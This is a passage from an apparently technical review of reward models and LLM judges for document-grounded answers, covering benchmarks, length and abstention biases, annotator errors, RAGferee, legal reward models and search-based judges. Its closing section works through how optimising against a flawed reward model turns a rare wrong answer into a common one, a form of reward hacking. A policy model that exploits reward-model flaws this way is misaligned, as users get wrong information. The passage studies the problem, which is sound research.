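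When Xu and colleagues told each judge the one criterion that mattered, the results were more favourable to the explanation. Across the judges, this helped most on conciseness and on questions where abstaining is right, the two judgements that general models get wrong most often. It would not have helped a judge that couldn't recognise the better answer. However, as Selene-Mini's results showed, a higher abstention score can mean that the judge now abstains too readily. The gains over the whole benchmark were small, and the judges' verdicts depended on the order of the answers about as much as before.

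On completeness in summaries, the four general discriminative reward models that Coman and colleagues tested score between 69.7% and 72.9%, while the four RAGferee models, which were trained on grounded pairs, score between 62.9% and 66.9%. This is the only category in which every general model beats every specialised one. Completeness is the criterion closest to what chat users want, so general preferences may carry over well where chat users want what grounded tasks require. But the RAGferee training data contain no summaries, which could also explain their lower scores.

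### Length and style

Reward models often favour longer answers, which grounded tests often penalise. Xu and colleagues kept the two answers in most pairs similar in length, so that this bias can be separated from other faults.

A bias towards longer answers could not explain why Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 8.0% on abstention. In the pairs where abstaining is right, the better and worse answers have almost the same average length. The averages are also close in the faithfulness pairs, at 99 and 101 tokens for questions and 97 and 91 for summaries. If a reward model added a small bonus for every token, the bonuses would cancel in pairs of equal length. Individual pairs may differ more in length than the averages do, but the bonus would then favour the right answer about as often as the wrong one, which would push accuracy towards 50%.

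Length bias has more scope in the conciseness pairs for question answering, where the worse answers are on average 2.4 times as long. The general discriminative models vary widely on these:

| Reward model | Conciseness, questions | Abstaining is right |
|---|---|---|
| *Chance level* | *50* | *50* |
| InternLM2-7B | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 43.5 | 23.2 |
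| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 52.5 | 8.0 |

InternLM2-7B chooses the longer answer most of the time, as a length-biased model would. The 8B Skywork model shows no overall preference for the longer answer but has the worst abstention score of the four, so a reward model can evidently do poorly on abstention without having a length bias.

The results for OffsetBias, a judge trained from Llama 3 on adversarial examples designed to reduce such biases, support this. It scores 46.3% on conciseness in question answering, the highest of the 20 generative models that Xu and colleagues compared. But it scores only 11.2% when the right response is to abstain, 34.0% on faithfulness in question answering and 26.4% on faithfulness in summaries, where guessing would give 25%. The training seems to have reduced length bias without making the judge better at grounding.

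A discriminative reward model from the same project does no better. Jin and colleagues found that it had 60.8% accuracy on RAG-RewardBench, with 57.3% on citations and 50.0% on conflicting documents. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, another 8B reward model based on Llama 3, scored 61.4% overall. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in more than their exposure to adversarial examples, but it does not suggest that reducing these biases helps with retrieved documents.

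Style is harder to rule out than length, because ContextualJudgeBench doesn't match answers for tone, layout or specificity. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges reject good abstentions because of concreteness bias, a preference for answers that contain specific details. This bias is hard to distinguish from the effect of training data in which informative answers usually win, since such data could create it.

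Pan and colleagues go further and attribute both length bias and faithfulness bias to training that rewards a proxy instead of the quality it is meant to represent. That may be right as a general account of reward models, but a remedy for one bias won't necessarily cure the other, as OffsetBias shows fairly clearly.

### Longer inputs

Grounded prompts are much longer than the prompts in ordinary chat data. Jin and colleagues give RewardBench's average prompt length as 47 but don't state the unit. The source texts in ContextualJudgeBench average 1,048 tokens, well over ten times as long whether the 47 refers to words or tokens.

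The abstention results suggest that source length is not the main problem. The general reward models do far better when answering is right, where the documents average 1,444 tokens, than when abstaining is right, where the documents average only 418 tokens, a short input for any of these models.

Tang and colleagues provide a more detailed breakdown by length for generative judges on Long-RewardBench. Guessing would score 50%:

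| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 41.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

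Some of these judges clearly do badly on long inputs. OffsetBias accepts only about 8,000 tokens and scores zero on anything much longer. Con-J-Qwen2-7B has a limit of 32,000 tokens and scores almost zero at 128,000. But it already scores well below chance at 16,000, so the limit isn't the only problem. Scores this low mostly reflect missing or badly formatted verdicts.

Selene-Mini and Skywork-Critic-8B were not trained on long inputs, though both are built on a Llama model that can handle 128,000 tokens. Selene-Mini scores between 51% and 59% at every length, and Skywork-Critic-8B stays in about the same range up to 64,000 tokens. Both judges do poorly even on short inputs, which suggests that input length is not the cause.

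Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro even do best on the longest texts. But the mix of tasks changes with length, so the table can't isolate the effect of length for any judge. For example, 107 of the benchmark's 140 safety items are in the longest group.

The sharp fall at 4,000 tokens in the preliminary experiment is also less certain than it looked. Every judge in that experiment, including Llama-3.3-70B, scored below 50% on questions about a single document of that length, but Llama-3.3-70B scores 74.9% in the main test's 4K group. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the main test covers seven tasks and its 4K group may include much shorter texts. However, they suggest that the fall depends heavily on the task.

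Discriminative models give clearer evidence because they don't write a verdict. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.6% on long-document questions, 69.0% on citations and 80.5% on summaries. GRM-Llama3-8B, an older model, scored 55.4%, 60.0% and 47.5% on the same tasks. The summary scores need the usual caution because their labels are based on word overlap, but the newer model's results show that a general reward model can still rank answers to very long inputs fairly well.

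Enabling a judge to read more text doesn't solve the problem alone either. Tang and colleagues tried two standard methods on Con-J-Qwen2-7B: fine-tuning on long texts and YaRN, which rescales the model's position codes to handle longer inputs. Both methods raised the model's accuracy somewhat on long inputs but lowered it considerably on RewardBench.

Tang and colleagues also examined which tokens the models attend to. For each attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one, they calculated the share of tokens in the supporting facts that were among those the head weighted most heavily. A second, gradient-based measure estimated how much each token influenced the output. The supporting facts had a strong influence, but the heads attended heavily to irrelevant text. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models don't attend to the right parts of the source.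 This fits the finding that general reward models make limited use of documents, but the models must have made some use of facts that strongly influenced their output.

In ContextualJudgeBench, long sources lowered the stronger judges' accuracy mainly when the answers were long too. On the shortest answers, these judges did slightly better with the longest sources (64%) than with the shortest (57%). The main reason may be that a long answer contains more claims, each of which the judge has to find in a long source. The long answers also include many conciseness pairs, which may contribute to the drop.

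### Is checking support too hard for the model?

To judge faithfulness, a model has to find the relevant passage for each claim and decide whether the passage supports it. If reward models fail because they lack this ability, larger models and models trained to reason should do much better.

Prompted chat models improve with size. On faithfulness in question answering, Llama-3.1 rises from 34.8% at 8B to 58.0% at 70B, and GPT-4o scores 68.0% against GPT-4o-mini's 45.6%. The effect of reasoning is less clear. Llama-3.3-70B scores 68.0% on question answering and a version with additional reasoning training scores 74.0%, but both score 48.4% on summaries. o1 scores 84.4% on question answering and 59.2% on summaries. These are consistent accuracies, which require a correct verdict in both response orders, so part of the improvement with size may come from less sensitivity to order.

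Discriminative reward models improve much less with size. The 27B Skywork model scores 4 points higher than the 8B one on questions and 1.6 points lower on summaries. InternLM2 also gains 4 points on questions between 7B and 20B, and loses 0.4 on summaries. With 250 pairs in each category, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The two Skywork models also come from different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, there is no sign that general preference training makes good use of a larger model's ability.

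Small models can learn to check whether claims in short texts are supported. Xu and colleagues tested MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to detect unsupported claims, and it scored 83.2% on faithfulness in questions and 70.4% on summaries. MiniCheck gives each answer a separate probability, so chance is 50% and its scores are comparable with those of discriminative reward models. Those trained on general preference data score 71.2% to 76.8% on questions and 61.2% to 67.6% on summaries. MiniCheck's lead over the best of them is within sampling error, but it does at least as well as models up to four times its size.

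The 7B RAGferee model provides stronger evidence on questions. It scored 85.2% after training on only 4,000 grounded pairs, 14 points above InternLM2-7B. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it to compare texts from scratch. It probably already had most of that ability, and general preference training had done little to make other models use it.

On summaries, the same RAGferee model scored 66.8%, no better than InternLM2-7B's 67.6%, while the 24B RAGferee model reached 75.6%. Difficulty may therefore limit small models when the source is long and the errors are ones that people found in ordinary summaries. Checking support is also hard for newer judges. The models in Kumar and colleagues' 2026 tests were right slightly less than 80% of the time with the document in the prompt.

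The ability to recognise unsupported claims is not enough to recognise a good abstention. o3-mini scores 76.4% on faithfulness in questions but only 34.4% on abstention, and MiniCheck scores 93.6% when answering is right but 20.4% when abstaining is. Larger models hardly do better on abstention, with Llama-3.1-8B at 43.2% and the 70B version at 48.0%. One possible reason is that an abstention typically states that something is missing from the documents, so a detector that looks for a supporting passage may find none.

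### Do annotators give factual errors too little weight?

A reward model can inherit mistakes from its labels. Annotators may miss a factual error, or notice it and still prefer the answer because it is clearer or more useful. Either way, training would lead the model to penalize such errors too little.

The 411 pairs of summaries that Xu and colleagues used to check their order of criteria allow a rough estimate of the second effect. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of the pairs, but this includes 301 pairs in which the two summaries had equal factuality scores. In the other 110 pairs, one summary was more factual. The preferred summary was less factual in about 25 pairs (6% of 411), so annotators chose the more factual summary in about 85 of the 110 pairs, or 77%.

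In nearly a quarter of the pairs where it mattered, the annotators preferred the summary they had rated as less factual. This rate is substantial, although the summaries may have differed in other important ways. The estimate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. These annotators had to score each summary for factuality, which probably made them more careful than people who only choose the answer they like better.

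Labels like these would weaken a reward model's preference for factual answers without reversing it. If annotators choose the more factual answer with probability p, and the answers don't differ systematically in any other way, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when

score of the more factual answer − score of the other = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For p = 0.77, the difference is about 1.2, and the model would still rank every such pair correctly. Suppose that annotators also miss half of the errors and choose at random in those cases. Then p falls to about 0.64, and the difference to about 0.6. An advantage of 0.8 for better writing would now put the less factual answer first, which it would not do when the difference was 1.2. Inattentive labelling could therefore make a reward model more vulnerable to style, even if the labels favour factual answers overall.

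None of this shows that human labels caused the failures on grounded tests. Showing that would require training the same model twice on the same pairs, once with ordinary labels and once with labels from annotators who had checked every claim. The available comparison is much cruder. Prometheus-2-7B learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of human ones, but it scored only 27.2% on faithfulness in question answering and 32.0% on faithfulness in summaries, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Prometheus model did about as badly. Replacing human labels with a language model's therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement of faithfulness, but GPT-4 may have overlooked errors too.

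### Which explanations the evidence separates

The abstention failure is the best understood. Matched answer lengths rule out length bias as its main cause, short documents rule out input length, and MiniCheck's results show that skill at checking claims doesn't prevent it. The before-and-after comparisons point to general preference training itself. They can't show whether the training failed because it lacked abstentions or because it rewarded specific answers, since ordinary chat data probably do both. An experiment could separate these causes by adding the same number of document-based pairs to two copies of a general dataset, with documents that always contain the answer in one copy and sometimes lack it in the other. If only training on the second copy improved abstention, the lack of abstention examples would be the better explanation.

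A reward model that prefers longer answers may be applying a different standard of conciseness or showing length bias, and its scores are the same in either case. The preference is reasonable if users want detail and a bias if they don't. Instructions help distinguish the two in generative judges, many of which can pick the shorter answer when told to. Discriminative models receive no instructions, so they can't be tested this way.

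The cause is least settled for faithfulness. On questions with short sources, a 7B model is capable of checking whether the source supports the answer, so training is the more likely problem. On summaries, the sources are about four times as long and people found all of the errors, so the effects of long inputs and subtle errors are mixed together. A test that added irrelevant text to the articles but kept the same summaries and errors would separate them. Careless human labels could have affected all of these results, because no experiment has yet changed the labels alone.

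## Does training on grounded preferences close the gap, and how far does it carry?

Training on a few thousand grounded preference pairs closes much of the gap on questions about retrieved documents. Judgements of abstention and conciseness improve most, those of faithfulness improve less, and those of completeness hardly change. Only about half of the faithfulness gain carries over to summaries. On legal material, some models still improve clearly, while others barely improve.

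### Early reward models for summaries and web answers

Some of the first reward models for language were trained on grounded preferences. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with human annotators on 62.4% of the news pairs and the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 66.5%. Two annotators agreed with each other on 66.9%, so the larger model did about as well as labels this noisy can measure. But the models were only transferred from one kind of summarisation to another, and because annotators chose the better summary overall, the results are little evidence about faithfulness in particular.

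*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a reward model on comparisons of answers that quoted web pages, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum. The system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. These figures describe the whole system, including its web search, so they don't measure the reward model's accuracy on the new questions.

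### How RAGferee turns search questions into preference pairs

Preference data of this kind are expensive to collect from people. Coman and colleagues instead built the RAGferee pairs from an existing question-answering dataset, with language models doing the writing and the labelling:

1. **Questions.** They started from about 800,000 web search queries in MS MARCO and dropped the 38% marked as having no answer, which left about 500,000. Each query comes with ten short passages, and MS MARCO's labels show which passages contributed to the answer.
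2. **Documents.** They looked up the web page behind each passage in a separate collection of about 10 million full documents. If a contributing passage had no match there, they relabelled the question as unanswerable.
3. **Sampling.** DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, tidied the wording of each query, removed unclear or harmful ones, and sorted the rest by topic, difficulty, popularity and how quickly the answer goes out of date. Coman and colleagues then drew 50,000 questions, 5,000 of them unanswerable, and took the rarest kinds first.
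4. **Answers.** Fifteen open models, from 7 billion parameters up to Mixtral-8x22B, answered the questions from the documents.
5. **Labels.** DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each answer addressed the question, whether the documents supported it, and whether it declined when it should have.
6. **Pairs.** For an answerable question, the better answer had to be both relevant and supported, and the worse one had to fail on one of those counts. For an unanswerable question, the better answer declined and the worse one tried to answer. This produced 5,000 pairs, of which 4,000 were for training and 500 for testing.

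The second step makes the unanswerable questions hard. Suppose someone asks for the usual dose of a medicine, and the only passage that gives the dose has no match in the document collection. Other documents still discuss the medicine's uses and side effects, so a model could use them to write a plausible answer that they don't support. Coman and colleagues discarded MS MARCO's own unanswerable questions because they considered them too easy.

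This shortcut probably mislabels some questions. A question may still be answerable when the passage is missing, because another document may contain the same fact, and the full documents hold more text than the passages that the MS MARCO annotators read. Coman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody compared DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgements.

The sampling reduced the share of simple questions from 66% of the 500,000 to 25% of the final 5,000, and raised the share of questions that require several steps of reasoning from 1% to 8%. Coman and colleagues also balanced how often each model's answers appeared. Each time they used a model's answer as the better or worse one, they multiplied that model's chance of filling the same role again by 0.9. As a result, each model wrote between 6.1% and 7.3% of the better answers and between 5.6% and 8.7% of the worse ones. A reward model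 would therefore gain little from learning to recognise a particular model's style, which is a clear advantage over pairs that set a strong model against a weak one.

Most of the computing went into preparing the data. Sorting the queries, writing the answers and labelling them took 496 GPU-hours, while training each reward model took 3 to 8.

### What improved and what didn't

The four RAGferee models average between 70.0% and 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model. The table shows Coman and colleagues' published scores, averaged separately for the four general discriminative models and the four RAGferee models. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

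| Category | General models | RAGferee models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering is right | 86.2 | 92.5 | +6.3 |
| Abstaining is right | 18.7 | 75.5 | +56.8 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 74.0 | 85.5 | +11.5 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Completeness, questions | 57.2 | 62.7 | +5.5 |
| Completeness, summaries | 70.8 | 64.8 | −6.0 |
| Conciseness, questions | 35.2 | 76.9 | +41.7 |
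| Conciseness, summaries | 45.4 | 54.9 | +9.5 |
| Average | 56.6 | 73.0 | +16.4 |

Two of the eight categories, abstention on unanswerable questions and conciseness in question answering, account for three quarters of the average gain. The abstention gain came from about 400 training pairs in which declining was right. The models also became slightly better at recognising when an answer was right, so the gain didn't come from a blanket preference for declining.

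The conciseness gain is more surprising, since none of the pairing rules involves length. It may come from the reference answers. In the final set, 63% of the questions have a reference answer of at most 19 words, and DeepSeek-V3 took the reference into account when judging whether an answer addressed the question. Padded answers could therefore have lost.

The models improve less on summaries than on questions in faithfulness, conciseness and completeness. Coman and colleagues attribute this to a pipeline designed for question answering. The models still trail Skywork's on completeness in summaries, perhaps because the pairing rules contain no criterion for completeness. Under those rules, an answer that covers half of the relevant facts can still be preferred if it is relevant and supported.

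Some of the difference between the two groups in the table could also come from the language models they started from. RAGferee uses Qwen-2.5 and Mistral models, while the general reward models were built on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and InternLM2. This is probably not the main cause, because the models trained without documents share RAGferee's starting models and did no better than the general ones.

Coman and colleagues also trained generative versions, which read both answers and write only "A" or "B". These can be compared with their starting models. Average consistent accuracy, for which guessing would score 25%, rose from 28.0% to 46.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 37.3% to 53.9% for the 14B version, from 22.3% to 50.0% for Mistral-Nemo and from 42.4% to 50.4% for Mistral-Small. Training helped much less on summaries. Mistral-Small's score fell from 42.8% to 37.2% on faithfulness and from 47.0%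 to 33.5% on completeness, and Mistral-Nemo's faithfulness score barely changed. Only the 14B version beats every other generative model except o1, although Coman and colleagues state that all four do. The other three score below DeepSeek-R1's 51.9%.

### How many grounded pairs are enough?

Reward models need very few grounded preference pairs to outperform general ones, at least on this benchmark. Coman and colleagues retrained their discriminative models on subsets of the data and averaged the results. With 500 pairs, the models beat most of the general reward models, and with 1,000 they beat every earlier model in the comparison. Accuracy was highest with the full training set of 4,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much accuracy would improve with more data of the same kind.

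The claim about 1,000 pairs is slightly off because it uses o1's consistent accuracy, 55.3%. On the measure used for discriminative models, o1 averages 61.8%. The models trained on 1,000 pairs beat the 27B Skywork model, which scored 59.7%, but they may not have beaten o1. The models trained on all 4,000 pairs beat o1 by 8 to 13 points.

InternLM2's reward models were trained on 2.4 million general preference pairs, 600 times the number of grounded pairs, and averaged 50.1% and 57.0%, so more general data is evidently a poor substitute for a small amount of grounded data.

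The difference is even larger on the 500 RAGferee test pairs, which resemble the training pairs. The general models score between 46.6% and 57.0%, and the RAGferee models between 77.4% and 83.4%. General models do far better on *OpenGenAlign*, choosing correctly on about three quarters of the pairs. The balanced authorship of the RAGferee pairs may explain part of this difference, since the better answer is less likely to be the better written one. Errors in DeepSeek-V3's labels could also lower the general models' scores, and the RAGferee models might have learned to reproduce those errors.

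### From general documents to law

A reward model trained on web questions might still fail on specialised documents. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues tested this with LegalRewardBench, a set of preference pairs based on 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

Each question came with six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage with the answer, and three left out that passage and everything else from the same part of the source. The remaining passages were chosen at random, by keyword or by similarity of meaning. When the answer was missing, the models that wrote the candidate answers abstained 95% of the time if the passages were random, but only about 74% of the time if a search had picked passages on the same topic.

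Four open models answered every question under all six conditions, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled the 2,400 answers. Answers to the same question were ranked first by whether they attempted an answer, then by faithfulness, correctness and completeness, except when the passages didn't contain the answer, in which case the ranking depended only on whether the model abstained. This left 1,220 preference pairs. Three other models labelled the same answers independently, and their labels reversed the preference in only 1.2% of the pairs.

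Franzone and colleagues then trained small chat models with DPO and used the trained models' probabilities as scores. The table gives pairwise accuracy on 280 held-out legal pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The "general grounded pairs" are 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| General grounded pairs | 66.4 | 67.6 |
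| Legal pairs | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| General grounded and legal pairs | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| General grounded and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4 | 84.9 |

Training on general grounded pairs, with no legal data, raised Ministral-8B's score by 8.3 points and Gemma's by 4.6, more than training on the original legal pairs did. This is decent evidence that judging an answer against documents is partly a general skill. However, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, and Gemma's gain could easily be due to chance.

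The score jumped to 84.9% after Franzone and colleagues rewrote the legal pairs to even out the answers' lengths. Interpreting that jump requires knowing how they calculated the scores.

### Total and average log-probability

Franzone and colleagues scored an answer of T tokens either by its total log-probability or by the average per token:

total score = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)

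average score = total score / T

The total favours short answers. The average removes this length penalty but can favour long answers, because many tokens in a long, fluent answer are easy to predict from the tokens before them.

The original legal pairs show how much this can matter. Abstentions in them average 11 or 12 tokens and attempted answers 94 to 104. Take an abstention of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and an answer of 104 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8:

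| | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, 12 tokens | −8.3 | −0.69 |
| Answer, 104 tokens | −23.2 | −0.22 |

The abstention ranks above the answer by total but below it by average, whatever the documents contain. Franzone and colleagues used the total for ContextualJudgeBench and the average for the legal pairs.

A judge could exploit these lengths without reading anything. Of the 280 held-out pairs, 159 originally compared a good answer with a needless abstention, and 83 compared a good abstention with an unsupported answer. Always choosing the longer response would have been right on 159 of those 242 pairs, or 66%, so Franzone and colleagues had good reason to even out the lengths.

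### The test pairs were rewritten too

Ministral-8B wrote longer replacements for the short responses. It expanded correct abstentions to two or three sentences that explained what was missing. It replaced needless abstentions with confident answers from general legal knowledge, under instructions to ignore the passages and not to refuse. It also replaced some very short incomplete answers.

Franzone and colleagues rewrote the test pairs as well as the training pairs. Their confidence intervals are for the second version of the benchmark, and their list of computing times includes half an hour for rewriting the 156 test pairs. The 84.9% accuracy is therefore for rewritten pairs, and the rewriting changed what those pairs test.

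In the 159 pairs where answering was right, the reward model originally had to score an answer above an abstention. After the rewriting, both responses are answers, and the wrong one comes from a model that was told to ignore the passages. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness, but the benchmark no longer penalises a reward model for favouring abstentions too readily, because they now appear mainly where they are right. A reward model that always scored abstentions higher would get all 83 abstention pairs right and lose nothing on the other pairs.

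The replacements may also be recognisable by their style. Ministral-8B wrote the wrong response in one group of pairs and the right one in the other, using a fixed prompt for each group. The answers written without the passages never cite them, whereas genuine answers in this dataset often refer to "the provided context". A reward model that learned to prefer polite refusals and answers that mention the context could get nearly all of the 242 pairs right without checking any claims. If it got all 242 right and half of the other 38, it would score 93%.

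It is unknown whether the trained models did this, but one result suggests that the gain doesn't extend far beyond the rewritten pairs. On the ContextualJudgeBench test pairs, which were not rewritten, Ministral-8B scored 73.7% after training on general grounded pairs and the original legal pairs. When length-balanced rewrites replaced the original legal pairs, it scored 72.7%, and averaged 72.0% over three runs. Rewriting the legal pairs raised the score by 19 points on the rewritten test but did not raise it on ContextualJudgeBench. The comparison is not decisive, because the general grounded training pairs also come from ContextualJudgeBench and may have left little for the legal pairs to add.

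Scoring the trained models on the original test pairs with the passages removed, or having lawyers write the replacements, would help settle the matter. Until then, the 8.3 points from general grounded pairs are a better estimate of transfer to law than the 25.6 points from the full mixture. That estimate also relies on the rewritten test, although the training data behind it contained none of the replacements.

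Ministral-8B's gains on ContextualJudgeBench resemble RAGferee's. After training on the full mixture, its accuracy on pairs where abstaining was right rose from 30% to 78%. Faithfulness accuracy rose from 74% to 80% on questions but stayed at 56.8% on summaries, and completeness accuracy reached only 50.0% on questions and 44.7% on summaries. Each figure comes from about 50 pairs, so only the abstention gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Franzone and colleagues read 40 of the remaining mistakes and found that 55% concerned completeness. They attribute this to the training mixture, which has far more abstention pairs than completeness pairs.

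Ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers alone raised Ministral-8B from 56.8% to 60.3% on ContextualJudgeBench, while DPO on the same data raised it to 72.7%. Training evidently needs to include the worse answers too, at least when the model's probabilities serve as the score.

### From Victorian to US law

Two American tests avoid the problem of rewritten answers. One has 500 yes/no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute, and the other has 117 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam, each with a passage from US case law. Franzone and colleagues tested three models before and after training on general grounded and legal pairs:

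| Model | Housing law | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2 → 70.4 | 56.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8 → 55.4 | 54.7 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 → 53.0 | 60.7 → 61.5 |

Only Ministral-8B's gain on housing law is large. On the bar exam, a 4.3-point difference amounts to five questions, and none of the gains is distinguishable from chance.

Before training, Ministral-8B preferred "Yes" almost regardless of the statute. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the questions whose answer was yes and 74.2% of those whose answer was no, an average of 67.4%. Since about 54% of the correct answers are yes, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, so the published 70.4% may come from a different run. Both figures are well above the accuracy before training. Response length can't explain the change, because both responses contain only a conclusion.

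The Qwen models' results are harder to explain. Qwen3.5-9B gained 13.6 points on ContextualJudgeBench from the same kind of training, and its accuracy on cases where abstaining was the right response rose from 20% to 60%, yet it gained only 2.6 points on housing law. Learning when to abstain may help little on a test where the statute always settles the question. Franzone and colleagues suggest that grounding transfers more easily than legal reasoning, which fits Ministral-8B's results but not the Qwen models' small gains on plain statute questions.

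### Evaluators that look for evidence first

RAGferee and the legal models judge an answer in one pass. A reward model can also reason or gather evidence before it decides. On ContextualJudgeBench, reasoning helped o1 with faithfulness in question answering, but o1 remained weak on abstention.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as a generative reward model that can search before judging. The model reads a question and two long answers, then decides whether to search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv or medical papers on PubMed. It adds any results to its input and can search again before giving a verdict.

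The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model judge each pair several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with the wrong verdict earns 0. One with the right verdict earns 1, plus up to 0.5 for choosing a suitable search tool. The update then depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If five attempts earn 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.8. The two attempts that searched well and judged correctly get an advantage of about +1.0 each, the one that judged correctly without a suitable search gets +0.3, and the two that judged wrongly get −1.2 each. The model therefore learns to judge correctly and, less strongly, to search.

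How often the model searched depended on how Hu and colleagues combined these rewards. With no reward for searching, it mostly stopped searching and guessed. When they rewarded searches even if the verdict was wrong, it searched far too much.

They built 27,000 training pairs cheaply by having one language model answer each question twice, with and without a reference document, and counting the answer written with the document as the better one. On 2,000 test pairs made the same way, where guessing would score 50%, the results were:

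| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 49.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, a reasoning judge | 54.2 | – |
| RM-R1 7B, trained on the same 27,000 pairs | 68.0 | – |
| OpenReward 7B | – | 91.3 |

Search alone added 2 to 9 points for the untrained judges in this table, and training without search added 14 for RM-R1. OpenReward had both and scored far higher than the judges with only one. Its 23-point lead over RM-R1 after training may not come entirely from the evidence, because the two judges also differ in their earlier training.

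The labels are a larger worry. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with them on only 33% of the medical pairs without search and 34% with it, so it preferred the answer written without the document about two thirds of the time. It may have mistaken fluency for quality, or some of the answers written from a single document may be worse, since the method doesn't check them. In the second case, part of OpenReward's 91.3% would reflect an ability to recognise answers written from a document. RM-R1's improvement without search suggests that the answers contain clues to how they were written. Replacing OpenReward's search results with irrelevant ones would show how much it relies on them.

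OpenReward's judge checks claims by searching outside the prompt, so it could reward an answer that is true but unfaithful to the supplied source. It would suit grounded tasks better if it searched only within that source, which might also help when the source is long.

Other recent work on tool-using judges focuses on different material. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges trained on reasoning, code evaluation and safety.

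### Do specialised models keep their general accuracy?

Reward models trained on grounded pairs keep their accuracy on general preferences when the training data also include general pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled comparison, adding grounded pairs to a general mixture left RewardBench accuracy at about 86%.

Training on grounded pairs alone is riskier. The RAGferee models scored close to chance on RAG-RewardBench's harmlessness pairs, where the four general models scored between 63% and 86%. Coman and colleagues published no results on a general benchmark such as RewardBench, so nobody knows how much else the models lost.

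The strength of the training also matters. In DPO, a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. When Franzone and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01, Ministral-8B's accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell from 73.7% to 70.1%. They attribute the drop to the model forgetting how to follow instructions.

OpenReward scored 77.7% on RewardBench and 79.4% on PandaLM, another general test of judges. Hu and colleagues give no scores for the model before training, so it is unclear whether it kept its general accuracy. OpenReward did at least as well as most of the judges they compared it with. On RewardBench, RM-R1 scored 68.3% and JudgeLRM-7B 74.5%, although both had seen many of the test cases in training, while RRM-7B scored 78.5% after training on 420,000 examples. All four RewardBench scores are low for that benchmark.

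Narrowness is a problem for specialised judges in general, including those trained on chat and reasoning. *JudgePanel* (2026) compares such judges with ordinary language models on four general benchmarks and finds no consistent advantage for the specialised ones, even at 70 billion parameters. Some models' results vary from test to test, including those of Skywork-Critic-70B, which ranked first on RAG-RewardBench but did badly on ContextualJudgeBench.

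## Does a more accurate reward model produce better grounded text?

A more accurate reward model probably does produce better grounded text, but accuracy on a fixed test is an imperfect guide. In the most direct comparison on grounded tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the same language models with a grounded reward model and with the best general one. The models trained with the grounded one did clearly better when o3 judged the outputs. In another experiment, the most accurate reward models did not produce the best language models. Test accuracy is measured on answers that already exist, and training changes which answers the language model writes.

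### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose a policy describes the restaurant that closes at 9 pm. In 98% of cases it writes a plain description with the right closing time, and in the other 2% it writes a warm one that wrongly gives it as 10 pm. The reward model scores the warm description 2.1 and any plain one about 1.3.

This mistake would barely show up in a test that draws random pairs from the policy's answers. Only about 4% of the pairs (2 × 0.98 × 0.02) contain one description of each kind, so a reward model that ranked all the other pairs correctly would have an accuracy of 96%. How many users read the wrong closing time depends on what the developer does with the scores:

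| Use of the scores | Wrong closing time |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Best of 4 | 8% |
| Best of 32 | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning, ideal case with β = 0.1 | 98% |

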